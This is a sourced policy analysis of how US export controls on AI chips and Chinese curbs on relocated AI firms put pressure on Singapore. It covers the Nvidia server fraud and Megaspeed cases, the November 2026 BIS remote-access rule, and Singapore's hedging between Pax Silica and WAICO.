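The United States and China are both pressing Singapore about companies on its soil as it prepares to chair ASEAN and host both powers. The United States wants to know where the advanced chips sold through Singapore end up, while China wants to stop AI engineers and technology from leaving through Singapore.

The chip dispute began in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy them can try to get them through a buyer in another country, or it can rent time on chips in a foreign data centre. Singapore is an obvious place to try either because it is a trading hub where foreign companies can set up easily.

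### Where the bill goes and where the chips go

In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue. Shipments there came to less than 2% of revenue, according to Voronoi (2025), a data-graphics site. TrendForce reported that the billed share was about 22% in one quarter and that Nvidia described its shipments to Singapore as insignificant. Nvidia attributes the gap to central invoicing. A multinational might pay for servers through its Singapore office and have them delivered to a data centre in Japan.

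Nvidia has since begun to sort its revenue by where customers have their headquarters, and it recalculated earlier years the same way. Singapore no longer has its own line in *Segment Information*, the company's account of its revenue for the 2026 financial year.

| Revenue in the year to January 2025 | By billing address | By customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
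| Singapore | $23.7 billion | Included in "other" |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

The two columns allow a rough check on the explanation. Customers based outside the United States, Taiwan and China spent only $4.4 billion, so companies from those three places must account for at least $19 billion of the sales billed to Singapore. Chinese companies also spent $7.9 billion more than Nvidia billed to China, so they must have paid for some of their purchases through offices abroad. The accounts do not show how much of this spending went through Singapore, and it may include products Chinese companies can legally buy, such as gaming chips.

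The large billing figures are therefore little evidence of smuggling, but there could still be smuggling even though the shipping figures are small. Singapore's government puts physical deliveries at less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, and 1% that year was about $1.3 billion. Nvidia's figures also cover only its direct customers. If it sells a chip to Dell, which builds it into a server for a company in Singapore, Nvidia counts the sale as American.

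### The server fraud case

The best-documented case began with an anonymous tip-off. Singaporean police raided 22 locations on 26 February 2025, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*, and the next day prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use the servers they were buying. American suppliers ask who the end user is because they must not sell restricted chips to a banned user.

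Dell and Super Micro, both American companies, supplied servers to firms in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said the servers appeared to contain Nvidia AI chips but that he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

The case has grown since then. Chua (2026) reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* that prosecutors charged four companies in July 2026 and that the police had seized assets worth S$56 million (about US$43 million). One of the accused, the former chief executive of three of those companies, allegedly spent more than S$38 million in criminal proceeds on a house. He and the three companies are contesting all the charges against them (Chua, 2026).

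On 13 November, prosecutors charged a fifth person with consenting to money laundering by two more companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reported that the two companies had bought 917 servers in 41 transactions from Aperia International, one of the firms charged in July. The servers were worth more than US$100 million and the next hearing is on 4 January 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, which relays CNA's reporting.

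All five people and six companies face charges under Singapore's laws on fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors have not charged them with breaking American export controls, and the fraud charges do not require proof that any servers reached China. Singapore can therefore punish people who may have helped evade American controls without enforcing those controls. But this works only when somebody has lied, so a buyer who honestly planned to keep the servers and changed its mind a year later would be much harder to prosecute for fraud.

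### Megaspeed

Singapore's investigation also covers Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that rents out computing power. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. The case became a scandal in Washington in autumn 2026 because of ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former head of Megaspeed, Alice Huang.

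| Question | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did Megaspeed divert restricted chips to China? | American authorities suspect it, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Both countries are still investigating |
| Did Alice Huang make false declarations about server purchases? | Singapore's police found insufficient evidence |
| Did she mislead the police about her role? | The police concluded that she did, gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning |
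| Was she a Chinese spy? | American officials suspect it, and Beijing denies it. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage |

In a statement on 12 November, Singapore's home affairs ministry set out its findings and complained about the United States. American authorities had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024, but the ministry said it first learned of their interest on 24 June 2025, when American officials inspected the company, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). Singaporean police interviewed Huang that day and impounded her passport.

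The police then needed Super Micro's records to compare with what companies had declared in Singapore, but the company's cooperation was limited. Since September 2025 the police have repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help, and the ministry said they had received little. American investigators may have been protecting their own case. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, including its co-founder, with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of AI technology to China, as The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* reported.

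On 23 November the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related firms on its Entity List. American companies now need a licence to supply them, and the department will probably refuse most applications. It cited a "significant risk" that the firms could divert advanced computing products, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. No court has found that Megaspeed diverted anything.

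One of the seven firms is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Apex had prepaid Megaspeed and others about US$4.2 billion to rent computing capacity in South-East Asia, according to a source cited in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba called the listing erroneous and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

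### The American rule of November 2026

Renting chips is harder to police than smuggling them because the chips never enter China. For more than two years, companies in Singapore could buy advanced AI chips for their data centres without an American licence, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Chinese companies could then rent time on them. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the American think tank Institute for Progress that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026.

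On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule intended to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, though the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

The first main part requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS decides each application separately. It considers American national security, how well the country controls exports and how closely it works with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

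Chips for a company that is headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, don't need a licence if the required monthly reports are filed. If a Singaporean hospital group orders servers with Nvidia's best chips, its supplier needs a licence, even if no Chinese customer will ever use the machines. If an American cloud company orders the same servers, its supplier only has to report details such as the buyer, the product and the quantity. A local data-centre operator waiting for a licence could easily lose customers to an American one.

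The second part applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS counts linked data centres together, so splitting 1,000 chips equally between two sites that share work would not avoid the limit. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, are exempt.

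Chips that a data centre already owns can also fall under the rule if the operator starts renting them to a Chinese company. Operators that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS also claims that supplying chips for this kind of rental has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) expected that claim to surprise many companies in the region. If a Singaporean operator took legal advice in 2025 and rented to a Chinese customer, Washington could now consider the arrangement a violation.

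BIS put Singapore on the list of five because it thinks these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". BIS also warns in the rule that the Commerce Department could impose measures such as import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

### What Singapore will and will not enforce

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, the home affairs ministry said in its Megaspeed statement. It expects companies in Singapore to take those controls into account in their international business, and it acts against companies that use fraud to evade them.

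Singapore has its own export controls. The Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers weapons and listed goods that have both civilian and military uses, and it can apply even when the goods only pass through the country. Singapore also enforces UN Security Council sanctions. In 2022 it banned exports of certain electronics and computers to Russia, which the Security Council had not required. Singapore could therefore pass its own restrictions on chips for China, and choosing not to is a political decision as well as a legal position.

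Prime Minister Wong responded to the American rule on 17 November by offering to help US authorities carry out checks in Singapore. He said his government tracks the chips that companies use there and that "we know exactly how they are deployed", according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, which compiles reports from other outlets. He expected Singapore to lose some trade in chips that only pass through, but thought it could manage the loss. On the same day, Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, met Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls. They agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for Singaporean users to keep getting American technology.

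Four days later Wong was more explicit about the limits. In remarks compiled by HeadTopics' *PM Wong*, he said Singapore can see how companies use chips inside the country but does not control the chips they re-export. His government was discussing with Washington how it could help, for example by sharing information.

This is a sensible compromise, but the American licensing criteria will keep straining it. BIS considers each country's cooperation when it decides on licences, so a Singaporean bank's access to chips now depends partly on how much Singapore's government helps American investigators. Wong's offer was formally voluntary, but refusing would have put that access at risk.

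China directed its objections at Washington. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule a typical example of economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported that the commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures if the United States pressed ahead. Neither report quotes Chinese criticism of Singapore.

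### Companies that moved from China

Beijing has put more direct pressure on people who leave. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and the American company Meta then announced it was buying the start-up. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would review whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports, technology transfer and overseas investment. China later banned the founders from travelling abroad, according to a Financial Times report cited by AsiaOne.

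After MiroMind moved out of China and opened offices in Singapore, Japan and the United States, Chinese authorities told it not to send talent abroad, The Washington Post reported. They did so even though MiroMind had not sold itself to a foreign company. Its parent, Shanda, said only that it develops AI projects in several countries.

Both accounts of the restrictions on people come from press reports, and China's commerce ministry did not answer Reuters' questions. If the reports are accurate, registering a company in Singapore gives its staff little protection while they are still in China.

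Unlike the United States, China bases its claims mainly on citizenship and on where engineers developed the technology. Chinese law lets the authorities bar citizens from leaving the country on national security grounds and requires companies to get permission to export certain technologies. In 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies. Exporting a technology need not involve shipping anything, so Beijing could regard an engineer who moves to Singapore and rebuilds a system there as exporting it.

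The United States claims jurisdiction based on both a company's ownership and the hardware itself. Under the chip rules, a subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Quartz (2026) reported that BIS guidance issued in May 2026 said such licence requirements had applied since 2023. An advanced chip can also remain under American jurisdiction after a foreign company builds it into a server made abroad.

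A Chinese founder would therefore have to satisfy two sets of tests. Tan Yinglan, who runs the investment firm Insignia Ventures Partners, told Reuters that moving to Singapore works only if the founder no longer holds a Chinese passport and the company has no engineers, revenue, data or headquarters in China. Few young companies could manage this quickly, since changing nationality alone can take years. Companies have kept moving anyway, and one corporate services firm said it had helped about 50 Chinese AI-related companies set up in Singapore since 2024.

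Critics call it "Singapore-washing" when a Chinese company moves mainly to look Singaporean. Wong said in November that many Chinese investments were genuine and created local jobs, but he admitted that some companies abused Singapore's reputation to evade export controls. Officials cannot easily tell genuine investors from companies evading controls when they register, because both rent offices and hire local staff.

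### How much trust has this cost?

The United States has lost some confidence in Singapore, or at least in its companies. It put the country on a list of diversion risks and investigated Megaspeed for months before Singapore says it knew. But the list includes four other countries, and Washington is still negotiating access arrangements with Singapore. Much of the anger in Washington has been about American failures. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had not blacklisted Megaspeed sooner and questioned whether Nvidia had known its customer.

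Chinese views are harder to judge. Three days after Wong offered to help with American checks, Singapore and China launched talks to upgrade their free trade agreement. That suggests Beijing did not consider the offer a serious breach, although the two governments had probably planned the launch well before the chip rule appeared.

A Chinese treaty negotiator would still notice that the arrangement is one-sided. American officials inspect companies in Singapore to keep chips from Chinese users, and Singapore also belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain grouping. If Singapore offered to host the secretariat for the hypothetical incident-reporting treaty, Chinese officials would want to know whether American investigators could get the secretariat's files.

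Singapore could reassure them somewhat by keeping the two jobs apart. Its customs officers and police would handle export cases, while a treaty secretariat would have its own staff and computers and be legally immune from searches. Singapore could also publish general rules for foreign inspections, so that the American checks followed a procedure open to other governments with legitimate concerns. Neither step would satisfy Washington if Singapore used it to slow the checks.

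### Could chip tracing help verify an agreement?

If a treaty limited how much computing power a developer could use to train a model, inspectors would need to know where large groups of chips were, who owned them and who was using them. If Wong is right about how closely Singapore tracks the chips on its territory, it would be a good place to try such inspections. American and Chinese inspectors could each compare an operator's records with the serial numbers on its machines, then check whether their counts matched. The trial would also test Wong's claim, which no independent body appears to have checked publicly.

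The server cases show that such a system would need more than one country's records. Singapore could establish that servers had left for Malaysia but not where they went afterwards, and the supplier's records were in the United States. A treaty would have to make sellers report each sale and resale to a shared register, and give governments a deadline for answering inspectors' questions. Both powers would find this uncomfortable. Nvidia's customer records are commercially sensitive, and a Chinese company that had smuggled chips would be unlikely to register them.

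Counting chips would also not reveal what they were computing. A data centre could have the right number of chips and rent them all to a developer that was breaking the treaty's limit. Treaty drafters could borrow from the BIS rule, which adds up the capacity of linked data centres and traces subsidiaries to their ultimate parent. BIS applies these methods to companies from China and other embargoed countries, but a treaty would have to apply them to every large developer. Operators would also have to identify their customers, and inspectors would still need a way to check what those customers ran.

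Singapore's own policy would be less of an obstacle under a treaty. It refuses to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but it already enforces UN sanctions, and rules that both Washington and Beijing had accepted would be closer to those. Choosing inspectors would be a bigger problem. The Singaporean officials with the most practice at tracing chips gained it by investigating whether restricted hardware had reached China, and Beijing might not want them inspecting Chinese data centres.

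## How long can Singapore avoid choosing between the two powers?

Singapore can help American officials check on chips and still expand its trade with China because neither power has made it give up one relationship to keep the other. That is becoming less certain, because each power now has its own international grouping on AI and wants Singapore in it.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | United States | China |
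| Launch | December 2025, Washington | July 2026, Shanghai |
| Purpose | Secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and data centres | Coordinate AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and help developing countries build AI capabilities |
| Obligations | Non-binding declaration | An intergovernmental organisation, but with few practical duties made public |
| Members | 24 | 29 founders |
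| ASEAN members | Philippines, Singapore | Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar |
| Singapore's status | Founding signatory | Invited, still considering |

The membership figures come from The Straits Times in September 2026. That month Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNA that both groupings had yet to specify their practical commitments. This vagueness helps Singapore, because it is easier to belong to both groups when neither demands much.

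WAICO is closer to the subject of an AI treaty. If China develops its preferred rules on AI incidents there, a Singaporean drafter would want to be present. In *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses*, Hao (2026) also saw a commercial benefit, since the organisation could lower the cost of adopting AI if it supports compatible standards.

### What Singapore has joined, and what it has put off

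Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration on 12 December 2025 with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Its digital ministry said the text reflected a commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*.

The State Department said at the launch of Pax Silica that the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the department official who runs it, has described its purpose more bluntly. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he said the United States would win the AI race and had to make American-led systems "the global default". Chinese officials will probably pay more attention to his remarks than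 to the department's assurance.

On 9 September 2026, two members of parliament asked where Singapore stood on the two groupings. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, replied that the government was considering WAICO's invitation alongside its other engagements with China. She thought it more useful to look at the whole relationship with each partner than to compare individual initiatives. Singapore has a cyber dialogue with the United States, for example, and a digital policy dialogue with China. Asked about standards, Teo said it was still hard to tell which organisations would become influential, Lianhe Zaobao reported.

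By late November, Singapore did not appear to have announced a decision. Delay is a sensible hedge because refusing would offend Beijing, accepting might lead to Singapore losing its place in Pax Silica, and neither power has publicly set a deadline.

### The American letter and the Chinese offers

A draft State Department letter threatens Singapore's place in Pax Silica. Reuters reported on the letter in August, in a story the Indian Express carried as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. The letter is addressed to the 35 signatories of a June statement on AI, who include members of Pax Silica. The draft reads, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," and adds that countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

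Reuters could not determine when the department would send the letter or whether it might change the wording first, and the Reuters report did not name Singapore. Under the draft wording, Singapore could argue that the two groupings do not duplicate each other, because one deals with supply chains and the other mostly with development and governance. That argument might not persuade the American official who told Reuters that China had designed WAICO to advance "a competing vision for AI".

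Kazakhstan is the test case because in August it was the only country known to have joined both. In mid-November, The Tribune's *India joins US-led declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) still listed it as a Pax Silica signatory, so Washington had apparently not carried out its threat. But Kazakhstan may be getting special treatment because it has minerals that the United States badly wants.

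According to The Straits Times, the South China Morning Post reported in August that Chinese officials had lobbied ASEAN governments heavily before WAICO's launch and promised "exclusive privileges" to those that backed it. If early members do get something valuable, Singapore loses out by delaying.

The United States makes offers too. In July it launched AI SPARK, which gives money and technical help to Southeast Asian governments that want to use American AI in public services, CNA reported.

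### One week in November 2026

On Sunday 15 November, Singapore, the United States and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration at a Pax Silica meeting. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text. The signatories agreed to treat two things as a shared responsibility:

- **Sensitive technologies**, which "hostile actors" could use to gain a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage
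- **Critical infrastructure** behind AI supply chains, such as ports, energy systems and communications networks

The declaration does not name China or forbid anyone from joining WAICO. The signatories support cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies", so Singapore can still say it enforces only its own.

The declaration covers ports and terminals at risk of "hostile control", but nobody defined "hostile", and the signatories may not all mean the same thing by it. COSCO, a Chinese state-owned shipping group, runs container berths in Singapore in a joint venture with the local port operator. Singapore evidently sees no danger in that, but an American official might.

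The declaration also goes further politically than the one Singapore signed in 2025. Its signatories call themselves "aligned partners", even though Singapore's government refuses to align. Singapore could also have signed later. The Philippines, an American treaty ally, belongs to Pax Silica but was not among the first ten signatories. Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were due to sign the following week, according to The Tribune.

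The next day, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong attended ASEAN's summit with China in Manila. He welcomed a Chinese proposal to make 2027 the Year of ASEAN–China AI Cooperation and said ASEAN could use China's strengths in applying AI to raise productivity, according to The Business Times' *PM Wong urges swift conclusion of substantive South China Sea code* (2026). He also called for a South China Sea code of conduct that complies with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which is a harder subject for Beijing. The year of cooperation commits Singapore to very little, though as ASEAN's chair it will probably have to organise some events.

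Wong's contact with Donald Trump was informal. They sat next to each other at a dinner during an ASEAN–US summit, and Wong said they had a good conversation, according to The Business Times' *Daily Debrief*.

Prime Minister Wong met Xi Jinping formally in Shenzhen on 20 November. The meeting lasted 50 minutes according to The Straits Times' *PM Wong, Xi reaffirm close Singapore-China ties amid growing global tensions*, or 25 according to CNA's *Singapore-China ties have deepened even as global environment grows more complex*. Xi asked for closer strategic communication between Singapore and China. Wong had just warned the APEC summit against letting the region split into rival economic blocs.

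Neither leader publicly made Wong choose that week, which is a success for the policy. But on AI, the United States got Singapore's signature on a security statement, while China got Wong's welcome for a year of cooperation and more talks about using and governing AI.

### Has Beijing already ruled Singapore out?

Asked about the San Francisco Declaration on 16 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said there should be "no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings". *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) quotes no criticism of Singapore. Chinese state media had taken the same position in August, when the trade scholar Li Yong blamed Washington for forcing countries into binary choices in Global Times' *US AI take‑sides draft fuels tech split, a futile geopolitical gamble*.

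China's invitation to Singapore to join WAICO is the best evidence that Beijing still accepts it as a partner, because China launched the organisation seven months after Singapore helped found Pax Silica. However, recruiting a founder of the American group would be a diplomatic success for China whatever its officials thought of Singapore's impartiality.

Inviting Singapore to be one of about 30 members is also much easier than trusting it with a treaty, because as a member it could not do China much harm. China has not publicly said whether it would accept a Singaporean chair or a secretariat in Singapore.

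Taiwan could harden Beijing's attitude. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts Taiwan among the grouping's participants, although The Tribune's list of signatories does not include it. If Taiwan signed the group's declarations alongside governments, Beijing would object strongly, and Singapore would have to decide whether to stay.

### The price of displeasing China in 2016

China shows displeasure through actions as well as public statements. After the 2016 South China Sea ruling, it impounded nine Singaporean armoured troop carriers, which customs officers had seized from a commercial ship in Hong Kong.

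The customs case had some substance, since a Hong Kong court later convicted the shipping company of a licensing offence. But the Chinese foreign ministry also used the seizure to object to Singapore's military ties with Taiwan. Singapore got the vehicles back in January 2017. That May, its prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, did not attend a summit in Beijing on China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, reportedly because China had not invited him.

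By September 2017, Lee was in Beijing for talks with Xi. Singapore had neither withdrawn its statements on the ruling nor stopped training in Taiwan.

Liow recounts earlier quarrels with China that also passed. Chinese media attacked Singapore in 2004 after Lee made a private visit to Taiwan. At a regional meeting in 2010, China's foreign minister reportedly glared at his Singaporean counterpart while saying that China was a big country and other countries were small.

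Singapore can withstand an occasional bad year with China, but a Singaporean chairing AI talks might not be able to, because the technology would change a great deal while the Chinese delegation stayed away. Singapore and China could easily quarrel again over the South China Sea. The Business Times reported that ASEAN and China have provisionally agreed on about 80% of the paragraphs in a code of conduct for the area, but not on whether it should be legally binding. Those negotiations could continue under Singapore's ASEAN chairmanship in 2027.

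### Defence is the part Singapore has not hedged

Singapore gives American forces access to its bases, supports their rotational deployments and exchanges intelligence with Washington, Wong said in remarks that Liow quotes. In September 2019, Lee and Trump renewed the 1990 access agreement until 2035. A month later, Singapore upgraded its defence agreement with China, adding regular ministerial talks and larger exercises, but it did not give Chinese forces comparable use of its bases.

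New F-35 fighters will tie Singapore to the United States for decades. Singapore is buying 20 of them, with the first due by the end of 2026, and will train their crews in Arkansas, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong presents Trump with RSAF bomber jacket*. The jets depend on American software and spare parts, so Singapore could not switch to a Chinese supplier if relations with Washington worsened.

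Singapore's claim that it does not choose sides is therefore much more accurate about trade than about defence. China has known this for more than 30 years and has still become Singapore's largest trading partner. China can evidently tolerate this imbalance, at least in peacetime.

Technology falls in between. Singapore never formally banned Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, but in 2020 the contracts for its main 5G networks went to Ericsson and Nokia. Liow attributes this to a fear that further American restrictions could cripple Huawei and, with it, the network. American policy thus largely decided who built the core of the system, though Singapore never had to announce a choice between the powers. Huawei still supplies cloud technology and some other network equipment.

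### What opinion surveys show

The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a Singaporean research centre, regularly asks people across Southeast Asia which power they would choose if forced to align with one. In 2026, 52% chose China and 48% the United States, according to IANS's *The widening rift* (2026). But 43.8% also thought China could use its economic and military power to threaten their country. The institute mostly asks officials, academics, business people and others who follow regional affairs, so its results do not represent the general public.

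Those figures also cover the whole region. In Singapore alone, the Pew Research Center found in 2022 that 67% of adults viewed China favourably and 51% viewed the United States favourably. The survey is old, and liking a country is different from wanting to side with it, but the results suggest that an openly anti-Chinese policy would be unpopular. A related problem, according to Liow, is that Beijing has at times appealed to ethnic Chinese Singaporeans to influence Singapore's foreign policy.

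### Can Singapore stay useful to both?

Liow thinks the language of choosing sides reflects how great powers see the world. He argues that most other states reject it, and that even the United States and China remain tied by trade and a science agreement they renewed in December 2024. He advises Singapore to make itself so relevant to both powers' interests that neither would want to make it choose, but warns that this is getting harder. American officials use access to their market to influence other countries' trade with China, and Xi has warned those countries not to strike deals with the United States at China's expense.

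The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?*, an opinion piece from September 2026, gives a reason to doubt that Singapore can protect itself by being useful to both powers on AI. It argues that governments can bargain over tariffs and rare earths but not AI capability, because both powers think it will determine which of them is stronger. If so, any help Singapore gives one power with AI will look like harm to the other.

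The disagreement depends on the part of AI in question. The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide are running self-driving trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to launch a service there in 2028, The Straits Times reported. Chan pointed out that many countries already run Chinese models on Nvidia chips. For applications like these, Liow's advice works well.

The sceptical view is more convincing for the most advanced chips and models. Wong himself accepted in November that some split might be inevitable in sensitive, high-end areas, and unfortunately for Singapore, an AI treaty would mostly be about those areas.

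### Three conditions, and how they could fail

Hedging works only while both powers tolerate overlapping ties. It would become much harder if Washington sent its letter and then expelled a country for joining WAICO, or if China introduced a similar rule. Less obvious pressure to choose sides could come from Pax Silica's five proposed working groups, one of which covers supply chain security hubs. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that members discussed what the groups could deliver within six months. The Tribune reported that the signatories also want a joint list of technologies to protect. If membership came to require export controls on everything listed, Singapore would have to enforce restrictions on China that it has so far left to Washington.

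Both powers also have to keep finding Singapore useful, and one measure of this is whether their leaders visit. In October 2025, Wong said he hoped to welcome Trump in 2027, the fiftieth year of ASEAN–US relations, according to CNA's *US remains vital to continued peace, stability and prosperity of Southeast Asia*. Trump's absence alone would prove little, because American presidents often miss ASEAN summits. It would be far more serious if either government refused to send anyone to AI talks because Singapore was hosting them.

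The third condition is peace. Wong said on 21 November that Singapore would have space "so long as the two superpowers do not collide with one another". CNA's *Trump-Xi meeting offers relief but rivalry, distrust remain* reported that a year earlier he had called the truce between Trump and Xi temporary and predicted that the two countries would keep trying to insulate themselves from each other.

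In a war over Taiwan, American commanders would probably want to use Singapore's bases, and Beijing would demand that Singapore refuse. Singapore's government might have only days to decide. The hypothetical incident-reporting treaty would be especially valuable then, because either side could mistake an AI failure for an attack. But if American ships were using Singapore's ports, Chinese officials would be very unlikely to send warnings to a secretariat there.
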